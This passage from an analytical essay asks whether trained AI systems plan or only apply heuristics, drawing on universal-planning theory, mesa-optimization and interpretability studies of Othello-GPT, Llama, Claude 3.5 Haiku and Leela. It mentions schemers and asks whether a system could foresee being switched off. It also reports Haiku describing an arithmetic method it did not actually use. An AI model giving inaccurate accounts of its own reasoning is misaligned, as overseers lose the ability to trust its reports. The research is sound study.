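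McDermott doubts that a short list of such tricks would be enough. He thinks anyone who made the table small enough would have had to solve the ordinary problems of AI research, such as representing knowledge and keeping track of a topic. Block agrees that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but thinks they might postpone it long enough to match human conversation. Language models now hold long conversations from files that fit on a single disk, so an enormous reduction in size is clearly possible. We can't infer from the size of the full table whether what remains after the reduction is a set of rules, something more general, or a mixture.

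McDermott also shows how a full table could be derived from a program, if one existed, that modelled a person well enough to converse for an hour. A program that runs for a limited time on a limited set of inputs can pass through only finitely many states. An automatic procedure could therefore replace its loops with a tree of "if the judge types this, reply with that" until only the table remained. McDermott uses this to argue that we can't simply assume the table is unintelligent. It also shows that a table can contain the results of general reasoning without doing any. The tic-tac-toe table filled in by running minimax is a small example.

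### Tables that do exist

Of the 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board, only 5,478 can arise in proper play, so a complete table fits easily on any computer. In chess, a complete table is practical only for positions with few pieces. The Syzygy endgame tables, which volunteers completed in 2018, cover every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions with exactly seven pieces, and the files take up about 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Going from six pieces to seven multiplied both figures by more than a hundred.

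Full chess starts with 32 pieces and has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, according to an estimate by the computer scientist John Tromp. The Syzygy files use only about a third of a bit per position, because neighbouring positions often have the same result and so compress well. If we generously assume the same compression for full chess, a table of all these positions would need 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ bits. At Shieber's terabit per cubic centimetre, it would take up about 150,000 times the volume of the Earth.

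Chess is much more manageable than conversation, partly because the tables are organised differently. Block's machine looks up the whole conversation so far, while a chess table looks up only the current position, since it hardly matters how the players reached it. There are far more possible games than positions, so the chess table needs far fewer entries than one that looked up whole games. But this saving depends on knowing what can be safely forgotten. The rules of chess settle that, whereas in a negotiation a remark from the first minute may matter in the last, and somebody or something has to work out which remarks matter.

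The endgame tables store results rather than moves, such as whether a position is won or drawn and how far it is to the next capture or pawn move. To play, a program tries each legal move, looks up the resulting position and chooses the move with the best result. So even this very complete library is used with a search one move deep.

### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, robotics researchers argued about whether a machine could store a reaction to every situation. A classical planner works out a sequence of actions before it starts, and an unexpected event can make the sequence useless. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a *universal plan*, which gives an action for every situation the robot might encounter, so the robot can observe its situation and look up what to do. His standard example is a robot stacking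 toy blocks while a baby knocks them over.

In 1989, *AI Magazine* (Vol. 10, No. 4) printed Matthew Ginsberg's attack on universal planning, replies by Schoppers and David Chapman, and Ginsberg's answer to both. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg supposes that a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and that every combination of readings can occur. There are then 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot only has to choose between acting and waiting in each one, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans.

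Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could store a plan. Each gate, the basic component, has two inputs and is one of 16 types. With g gates and a possible actions, there are at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

different circuits. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. When we set the two counts equal for a robot that only acts or waits, 20 sensors require about 31,000 gates and 40 sensors about 15 billion. Ginsberg concludes that the number of gates we should expect to need grows exponentially with the number of sensors. It doesn't help to accept slightly wrong actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, since the simple decision whether to act already takes that many gates.

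This result concerns plans in general and leaves open how large any particular useful plan must be. A plan chosen at random gives unrelated answers in neighbouring situations and so can't be compressed, but nobody would want such a plan. Belrose and Pope raised the same objection to counting possible schemers, and Schoppers's defence also rested on it. According to Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, he argued that planning problems have structure that small universal plans can exploit. Ginsberg accepted that this was possible in principle, but thought Schoppers had yet to show that real problems have such structure.

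The two sides tested their views on a puzzle in which a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, which Ginsberg thought too many for a universal plan. Chapman (1989) answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a program that solves the puzzle efficiently. A short plan could use two rules. If any block is out of order, or rests on one that is, the robot moves the top block of that stack to the table. Otherwise, it adds the next letter to the tower. Each block moves at most twice, so these rules solve the puzzle within 18 moves from any arrangement.

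Ginsberg had already objected to a similar solution by Nils Nilsson, who gave his robot sensors that reported how much of "fruitcake" was complete and which block to move next. Ginsberg wrote that with such sensors, it was hardly surprising that a small plan was enough. He was right that a sensor can hide the hard part of a problem, but sensors differ in how much computation they do. The robot can tell whether a block is out of order just by looking down one stack, whereas a chess sensor that detected moves leading to a forced win would have to contain most of a chess program.

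Ginsberg's most persuasive example is the baby. Suppose it keeps moving the first block while the robot fetches the second. The two rules will keep repairing the tower as long as the baby keeps disturbing it, like the wasp in the popular story. A person would try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom, and her choice might depend on whose baby it was. A plan that included these responses would have to account for far more than the positions of the blocks.

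Ginsberg did think approximate plans were well suited to quick, largely automatic tasks such as playing a video game. He said expressly that he wasn't arguing against planning for every reasonably likely contingency, or "even for all the vaguely likely ones". But something unlikely will eventually happen, he argued, and the agent must then either plan afresh or accept limits that its designers set when they made the plan. Spending longer on an approximate plan also can't improve its answer, and Ginsberg suggested that the ability to improve an answer with more time separates thinking from reflexes.

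### Small, fast and complete

Bart Selman's 1994 result replaced the counting argument with one about specific problems. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Selman proved that if small universal plans could always produce the shortest route to the goal, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse. A plan is small if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe that the classes are all different, although nobody has proved it, and a collapse would mean that they are the same from some level upwards. The result holds even for stacking blocks. It doesn't apply to the two fruitcake rules, because they don't always find the shortest route.

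Jonsson and Backstrom set a weaker requirement: the plan must eventually reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable, however long the route. They proved that universal plans that are both small and fast still cannot meet this requirement for every planning problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a planning problem. The puzzle has n statements and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The robot can declare each statement true or false only once, and it can tick a condition when one of its parts holds. Its goal is to tick every condition, which it can do only if the puzzle has a solution. Since the robot needs at most 8n³ + 2n steps, a small and fast universal plan would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which very few computer scientists think is possible.

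The difficulty disappears if we drop either requirement. If the plan can be enormous, it can store the best action for every situation in a decision tree. With 40 yes-or-no facts about the world, the robot finds its action by answering 40 questions, although the tree may have 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) branches. If the plan can be slow, it can be a small program that searches for the shortest route from the current situation, takes the first step, and searches again.

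A third way out is to give up completeness. The theorem allows a small, fast plan that fails in some situations, and doesn't establish how many such situations there must be or whether they will ever arise. A library of narrow heuristics could therefore still be equivalent to general goal pursuit in practice, and equally dangerous.

The theorem also applies to planners. A planner that is small enough to physically exist and must act before a deadline is itself a small and fast plan, so it too must fail somewhere. Its advantage is that it can plan for longer when time allows. That helps with an unfamiliar obstacle that can wait until tomorrow, but much less with one that requires a response in half a second.

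### What chaining buys

A library can cover far more situations if it combines its routines. With 1,000 routines, each able to follow any other or itself, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ chains of five. Nobody has to write these plans down, and some will be plans that nobody thought of, so chaining is the most plausible way for a library of narrow rules to do something new.

But the library still has to find the right chain. Testing them all in some internal model would take about 32 years at a million chains a second. If the library instead stored a million chains that had worked, it would cover one in a billion of the possibilities, and the rest would exist only as possible combinations of its heuristics.

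Most chains make no sense. If each routine can sensibly follow only ten others, there are 1,000 × 10⁴ = 10 million chains of five routines. A selector could also choose one routine at a time. If it could identify which routine brought it closest to the target at each step, it would need at most 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 comparisons. To do that, it needs a measure of progress that works across many targets, and a way to predict what each routine will do or to undo the ones that don't help. A selector that works this way is doing search, even if each routine it chooses is narrow.

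Local choices can also go wrong in ways that a complete plan would avoid. Jonsson and Backstrom describe a planner that makes a new plan after every step and finds valid plans, but not always the shortest ones. A man who planned this way could get stuck trying to leave his house. If the light is on, he plans to switch it off and leave, and if it is off, he plans to switch it on and leave. Either plan would get him out of the door, but he carries out only the first step before planning again, so he flicks the switch forever. Shortest plans prevent this because every step brings him one step closer to the door.

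A selector that learns from experience can avoid comparing many of the possible routines. It might learn that a routine for opening a file usually comes before one for reading it, and never consider the alternatives. Barnett's switch-case agent goes further and assigns one routine to each kind of situation. Such selectors are fast and need little computation, but they can't choose well if they sort situations badly.

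### What routes a problem to its module

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty about the human mind. Some psychologists held that the mind consists almost entirely of modules, each specialised for one kind of problem. One proposed module detects people who cheat in social exchanges by taking a benefit without giving what they owe in return. Fodor asked how the mind recognises that a situation is a social exchange and should go to that module. Whatever decides this must consider many kinds of situations, most of which do not involve exchange, so it is less specialised than the module itself. If several specialised sorters share the job, something must decide which sorter gets which situation, and the same problem arises again.

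Peter Carruthers, who defends the view that the mind is made of many modules, replied that such a mind needs no central router. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he draws on the idea that information circulates widely and each module responds only to what fits it, as an enzyme acts only on molecules of the right shape. Several modules may respond at once and then compete for control.

Gigerenzer's work on the adaptive toolbox suggests another reply, that only a few heuristics are usually available at any moment. Someone comparing the populations of two cities can rely on name recognition only if she recognises exactly one of them. If she recognises both, she needs a rule that uses other knowledge, such as take-the-best. Her memory therefore limits which heuristics she can choose from, and feedback on earlier choices can narrow the options further.

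Both replies weaken Fodor's argument because a selector can accept every kind of input and still be simple. Fodor showed that something must accept a wide range of inputs, but not that it must understand them. Postal workers can sort letters on every subject by reading only the postcodes. Likewise, a selector that picks the strongest signal could consist of a single comparison between numbers.

A sorting office can route letters because someone has written postcodes on them, but situations seldom come labelled "social exchange", and a favour between neighbours may look nothing like a purchase in a shop. For the enzyme model to work, each module must detect its own kind of situation, and the strengths of their signals must be comparable. Evolution or training can adjust the signals over many past cases. In a new kind of situation, the wrong module may signal most strongly, and simply comparing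 signals won't reveal the error. So Fodor's objection is weak for familiar problems but much stronger for unfamiliar ones.

### Search as a compressed policy

These difficulties create some pressure for training to produce search. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when training will produce a system that does its own searching, which they call *mesa-optimization*. In their account, training can find good actions in advance and leave behind finely tuned heuristics, or the trained system can search for good actions when it meets a particular case.

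They compare the two in a simple model. An environment has N different kinds of case, and each needs its own way of acting. They measure the work in bits, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x bits to every case, and it spreads the rest over all N kinds. Each case then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

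Suppose P is 10,000, and training can use 4,000 of it to build a search procedure that adds 20 bits to every kind of case. With 10 kinds of case, heuristics alone give each kind 1,000 bits, while including search gives 600 + 20 = 620. With 1,000 kinds, heuristics alone give 10 bits each, and including search gives 6 + 20 = 26. The two options are equal at f(x)/x kinds of case, which here is 4,000/20 = 200. Above that number, including search always gives more bits per kind.

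The result depends heavily on the assumption that each kind of case needs a completely different way of acting, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in calling their model a toy model. If one rule serves 50 kinds of case, training has far fewer separate rules to optimize, and the break-even point is much higher.

Their second argument is that training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can describe complicated behaviour very briefly. A system could escape one maze by storing every turn, but if the maze is long enough, a general program for solving mazes is shorter than the list of turns. Training that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a system that can solve all mazes, even though it had seen only one.

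But a compressed policy need not use search. Anyone can escape from many mazes by walking with one hand on the wall. This rule is shorter than a search program, needs no map, and works whenever the exit is connected to the wall the walker is touching. It fails if she starts with her hand on a freestanding block of wall, because she then circles it forever. So pressure for compression is good evidence that training won't produce an enormous table, but weaker evidence that it will produce search rather than a few broad heuristics.

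Hubinger and colleagues list several pressures that favour heuristics over learned search. If developers penalise a system for taking a long time, it helps to do the work during training and store the results. Training usually improves a network in small steps, so it might never reach a complete search procedure if a partial one is useless. When developers build search into the program around a network, as they do for Go and chess, the network gains less from learning its own. And because developers spend far more computing power on training many models than on each run of them, Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that most of the work would generally go into tuning heuristics.

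### Where the generality goes

Several of these systems look free of general reasoning only because the reasoning happened earlier. Programmers thought of every reply in Block's table, and Schoppers used a planner to construct his universal plans. Once the library is complete, the system can run without the planner. For a task as limited as tic-tac-toe, the system then has no general reasoning left and plays just as well. In a world with too many situations to list, removing the planner leaves gaps that the library can't fill on its own. If developers retrain the library every week, the general part is the training, and people trying to stop the system have to deal with the training too.

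When a library can chain its routines in new ways to reach new targets, most of its generality comes from the selector. The selector must predict where a chain will lead and judge whether that is closer to the target. A system that can do this differs little from a planner with a large stock of ready-made steps. The claim that enough heuristics amount to general goal pursuit is true of this system, but because of the selector rather than the heuristics.

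Many real systems probably fall between these two. A trained selector may recognise broad kinds of situation, combine a few routines and look a step or two ahead, as the chess program does with its endgame tables. Such a system could handle nearly everything it meets in ordinary use, and Ginsberg's argument gives no reason to think otherwise. His remark about thinking and reflexes suggests a test of how much of the system's success comes from stored reactions. Researchers could give it unfamiliar problems and vary how long it may work on each. Extra time should barely help a fixed set of reactions, but a selector that searches should keep improving, at least until it reaches the limits of its world model.

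## What has been found inside trained networks

Varying how long a system may work tests it from the outside, but researchers can also look inside. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons but doesn't label what each neuron does, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They can train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To show that, researchers have to intervene, by switching neurons off or replacing their activations, and see how the output changes.

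### Local rules in Othello

In the board game Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces change sides. Othello-GPT is a small language model with 25 million parameters and 8 layers. It learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal moves, without ever receiving the board itself. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could read from its sixth layer whether each square was blank, the player's or the opponent's. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

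In 2024 another team studied how the network works out the board and the legal moves, and found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, if someone plays on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. This rule gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers then have to correct the error.

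The team found similar rules for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of pieces that can make a move legal, and 610 neurons each matched a group of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. F1 is high only if a neuron is active in nearly all the positions that contain one of its patterns and in almost no others. When the team switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5%. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%, because those neurons suppress moves. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

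The team's best guess was that the Othello network is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a short algorithm working alongside the heuristics. The network's top prediction is an illegal move in about 0.01% of cases, a mistake that a simple program following the rules of the game would never make.

One reader replied that a general algorithm could look exactly like this. An ordinary program for finding legal moves has a few nested loops, which a processor runs as a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, as they do in a network, an observer would see only a mass of separate rules. The reader suggested a test from the theory of computation, under which a collection of circuits counts as one algorithm if a short program can generate the right circuit for every problem size.

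The legal-move patterns pass a version of this test. A short instruction generates all 1,036 of them on an eight-by-eight board: from each square, look in each of the eight directions for one or more opposing pieces followed by one of your own. The network contains the patterns, but no one has found the instruction in it. The instruction would also generate all 2,256 patterns for a ten-by-ten board, but the network would have no rules for the new squares.

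The network's design also limits what we can infer from the missing algorithm. The obvious way to track the board is to update it after every move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't feed a finished board from a late layer back into an early one. The obvious algorithm was therefore never available, so training may not have favoured heuristics over it.

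### How language models add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also found local rules in general-purpose language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they gave four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model produce the answer, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on problems it had answered correctly. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for the arithmetic.

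One of these neurons is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and adds a little to the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. Rules like these can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule adds to the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another to the scores of even answers, and a third to the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 gain from all three, so a fourth rule that adds to the scores of answers below 165 would give 158 the highest score.

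Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had a larger number of relevant heuristic neurons, on average, than those it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might make mistakes where it had too few rules. On the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. This model's arithmetic errors therefore seem to come more from imprecise rules than from missing ones.

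The researchers chose the types by looking at patterns of activity, and assigned a neuron to a type if the overlap was above 60%. They acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the network. The models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it hard to add column by column, as taught in school.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that models add using something much closer to a single procedure. It reports that models represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape that combines circles with a steady rise. The middle layers combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm because adding on a circle means turning, as when an hour hand moves from 9 to 2 in five hours.

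More recent work found that one model uses the same neurons for several tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1, another 8-billion-parameter model, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer, and the same 28 are used in the study's other tasks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from an AI research company, explains that the neurons fall into groups that each work on one circle, which represents the sum's remainder when divided by a particular number. For 6 + 8, one group computes a remainder of 0 when dividing by 2, another computes a remainder of 4 when dividing by 5, and the remainders from all the circles together identify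 the sum as 14.

This makes the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues smaller than it first seems. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in their account, but in the other account it could be part of the circle for division by 2. They had already argued that such circles are only part of the mechanism. The reuse is the strongest evidence that the mechanism is a general procedure, because separate libraries for numbers, weekdays and months would not have to share neurons. Goodfire's interventions also support this, since moving the activations around the circles changes which month the model names, although the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size.

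A general procedure can also be unreliable. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested the same model on months questions with sums of up to 96. The model got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% right overall. Above 12 it must also subtract one or more twelves, which may explain some of the errors. Imprecise addition probably explains others, because further training on the task made the circles for the sum sharper. The mechanism serves many kinds of question but works well only for a narrow range of numbers.

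Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute network from units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and used it to trace the model's steps. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another looks up a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the 1.

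The lookup for 6 and 9 is a very narrow rule, but the model uses it in many different contexts. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A selector in the model must first detect that a citation calls for addition and determine which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model does this.

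### Looking ahead in chess and verse

The chess program Leela is a better test of whether networks look ahead than addition, which doesn't require planning. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network by itself. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

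The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela merely recognised the knight move as promising, information about h4 should have little effect on its choice. The researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker version. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

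The network's choice of first move depended especially on the square where White's second move would land. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the right first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Even the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had less than a third as much effect, measured in log odds. One component of the network often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the earlier one. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million comparable numbers in the network, sharply reduced the odds of the right move in more than 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

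This is strong evidence that the network represents its own future moves and uses them. Jenner and colleagues do not call it search, because they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. They also chose unusually hard positions, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not recapture on the square of the first move. This version of Leela was trained to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, so learning some of what search does would have helped it. A network trained on other material might not learn to do the same.

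Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead when it writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the break between the two lines. They also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly sampled poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

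The team found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans. Their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successful cases. *What's the plan?* (2026) compared this kind of planning across several language models and found circuits that parallel those in the Haiku model.

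Haiku also chains simple steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also associates Dallas directly with Austin, and it uses both routes in parallel. A researcher who found only the direct route might have concluded that the model was just recalling a memorised answer.

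### A theorem about general agents

Experiments like these can miss things, and they cover one network at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a result about any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, whatever is inside it.

They assume a world with finitely many states. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state in full, and has at least two actions. Chance may affect what an action does, but the probabilities never change. The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. Each goal is a series of up to n steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such series. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

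Given these assumptions, an outsider can work out how the world behaves just from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter tells it to push the door 100 times and to choose between two goals, at most r openings or more than r. Each goal requires a different first action, so the experimenter can see which one the robot chose. When r is 20, a competent robot aims for more than 20. When r is 90, it aims for at most 90. By trying every value of r, the experimenter finds that the robot switches at about 70 and learns that the door opens about 70% of the time.

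Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, the error is at most 0.07 when goals have up to 101 steps and δ = 0.1. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.2. If it keeps the same success rate on goals of 10,001 steps, the limit falls to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must make choices that accurately reflect the world if its goals are long enough.

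The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident one time in a thousand, then with 101 steps and δ = 0.1 the possible error is nearly five times the true probability. The agent could meet the conditions while acting as if the accident could never happen.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. They need to know which action is most likely to work next, but not how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from their choices. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that accept only one goal, such as the red-seeking lander. The original proof requires the agent to see everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world.

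Real agents seldom do well on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

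### Whether a lookup table contains a world model

The theorem refers only to an agent's choices, so it applies to a lookup table as much as to a planner. A table listing the best action for every combination of goal and history would be impossibly large in any interesting world, but the theorem puts no limit on size. If the experimenter tested this table on the sticky door, it would switch from one option to the other at about 70, just as the robot did. So the table contains a world model in the theorem's sense.

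The rows about that choice together encode one number, the probability that the door opens, but the table doesn't use that number to choose. If someone oils the door, a planner only has to update the number, but someone has to rewrite the table row by row, as with the tic-tac-toe table. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent plans with it.

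The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a library of heuristics from a planner, but it does show that any library that reliably achieves many long goals must carry information about what its actions lead to. Another system could extract that information and plan with it, so the library is more dangerous than its own behaviour suggests if someone connects it to a planner.

The theorem assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, so the proof as it stands does not cover irreversible events, such as someone switching the agent off for good. Many of the events that matter most for safety are irreversible. The theorem therefore does not show that such a library must foresee attempts to stop it. The proof also rests mainly on the assumption that the agent is competent at many long goals, which is close to assuming general goal pursuit from the start. Someone can accept the whole proof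 and still doubt that heuristics could ever be that competent.

### Planning made of heuristics

If a table can contain a world model and a network can look ahead using narrow rules, heuristics and planning may not really differ. In 2024 one researcher hypothesized that a neural network contains only a bag of heuristics. On this view, every layer holds many simple functions learned from the training data, and later layers combine their outputs. Anything that looks like reasoning would be many of these functions working together.

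The researcher admitted that the hypothesis has a serious weakness. It is consistent with any behaviour, because we can break down almost any computation into simple rules if we allow enough of them. The researcher thought it would be easier to test the narrower claim that people will be able to understand networks by breaking them down this way. A critic replied that simple parts don't guarantee this, since a computer is hard to understand even though each of its logic gates is easy to understand. The critic suggested adding testable limits, such as requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others.

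An experiment on a simple code shows that the two views are hard to separate without such limits. The code replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 was good at decoding shifts of 13, which are common on the internet, and did better on small shifts than on large ones. One reader took the second result as evidence of a general procedure that moves one letter at a time and sometimes makes a mistake. The person who proposed the hypothesis attributed it to a heuristic that moves a letter one place and can be chained only a few times. Both accounts predict much the same scores. To choose between them, researchers would have to look inside the model for separate rules that turn *b* into *a*, *c* into *b* and so on, and for the mechanism that chains them.

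*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an earlier essay, takes a middle position. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She has no time for a systematic search, but years of searching have shaped her heuristics, and she may still skip ahead along a familiar line. The essay argues that a network with a fixed number of layers would waste space by repeating the same step in each one, so we should expect a messy collection of heuristics with some search-like parts. Planning would then be a matter of degree, increasing gradually in more capable models.

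Leela fits this description well, since it looks ahead along at least one line but nobody has shown that it runs a systematic search. The shared addition neurons in Llama fit less well, because the essay predicted that a model's heuristics would often not carry over between contexts. For example, it predicted that a model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search method could handle both. A commenter also objected that small transformers can learn new tasks from examples in a prompt about as well as a standard training algorithm does, which suggests they implement something fairly systematic.

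The contrast between heuristics and goal pursuit survives these findings, but we should look for it in how a system's parts are organised, and particularly in whether the system has a target that someone can replace, as the minimax program does. A chess program that searches and one that looks up its moves both run on logic gates, and examining the gates one by one would not reveal which is which. Haiku has a replaceable target when it writes rhymes. When the researchers inserted "green", the model usually composed a line that ended in "green". But that target lasts for only one line, and none of these experiments looked for a target that persists from one task to the next.

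They also examined only single passes through a network, but current AI systems make many passes, writing down intermediate steps and reading them back. In theory, even a predictor slightly more complicated than linear regression can carry out any algorithm this way. A chess grandmaster with ten minutes instead of one second can use the same heuristics to search, trying a move in her head, judging the position, then trying another. A model that writes out its reasoning can do the same, which supports Carlsmith's point that finding heuristics inside a system doesn't settle whether the whole system plans.

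## Recovering from setbacks and reaching new goals

A model that writes out its reasoning can notice that a step has failed and try something else. On a long task this helps a great deal. If a task has 100 steps that each fail 2% of the time, repairing nine failures in ten raises the chance of finishing from 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. With n steps, a failure rate f and a repair rate r, the chance of finishing is

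(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ.

This formula assumes that the cause of a failure does not affect the chance of repairing it, which is doubtful for a library of heuristics. Suppose the rule for opening files fails because nobody anticipated a file's format. The repair rule, which covers missing files and expired passwords, probably does not cover that format either. If every failure has an unfamiliar cause that also defeats the repair rule, r is zero and the chance of finishing the task falls back to 13%. If half the failures are familiar and the system repairs 90% of those but none of the unfamiliar ones, then 1.1% of steps end the task and the chance of finishing is 33%. A developer who tested the system only on familiar failures would measure a repair rate of 90% and expect an 82% chance of finishing.

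A planner can fail in the same way, because it works out repairs from its world model, which may be wrong about whatever caused the failure. But a planner that learns can use the failure to correct its model before trying again. We therefore need to know whether real systems' repairs fail in the same situations as their rules.

### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. They converted taxi ride records into sequences that listed an origin, a destination and then turns such as "east" and "north". The networks never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes; another from 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, made to imitate changing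 traffic; and a third from 91 million aimless walks.

The networks performed well on new goals, at least when a new goal meant a pair of places they had not seen together. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations of all three networks more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then added detours by occasionally replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The training rides averaged about 38 turns, so if the test rides were similar, a 1% chance per turn would affect about 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 32% of them. The 30-point fall is therefore about what we would see if a single detour usually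 ruined the ride. The network's repair rate in the formula was close to zero.

The network trained on aimless walks did far better, completing 74% of rides even when the researchers overruled three turns in four. Its additional training data and parameters probably don't explain the difference, because the network trained on varied shortest routes also had more of both than the shortest-route network, yet broke down as badly as that network did. More likely, the aimless walks covered many positions that a sensible driver never gets into, so that few detours took the network outside its training.

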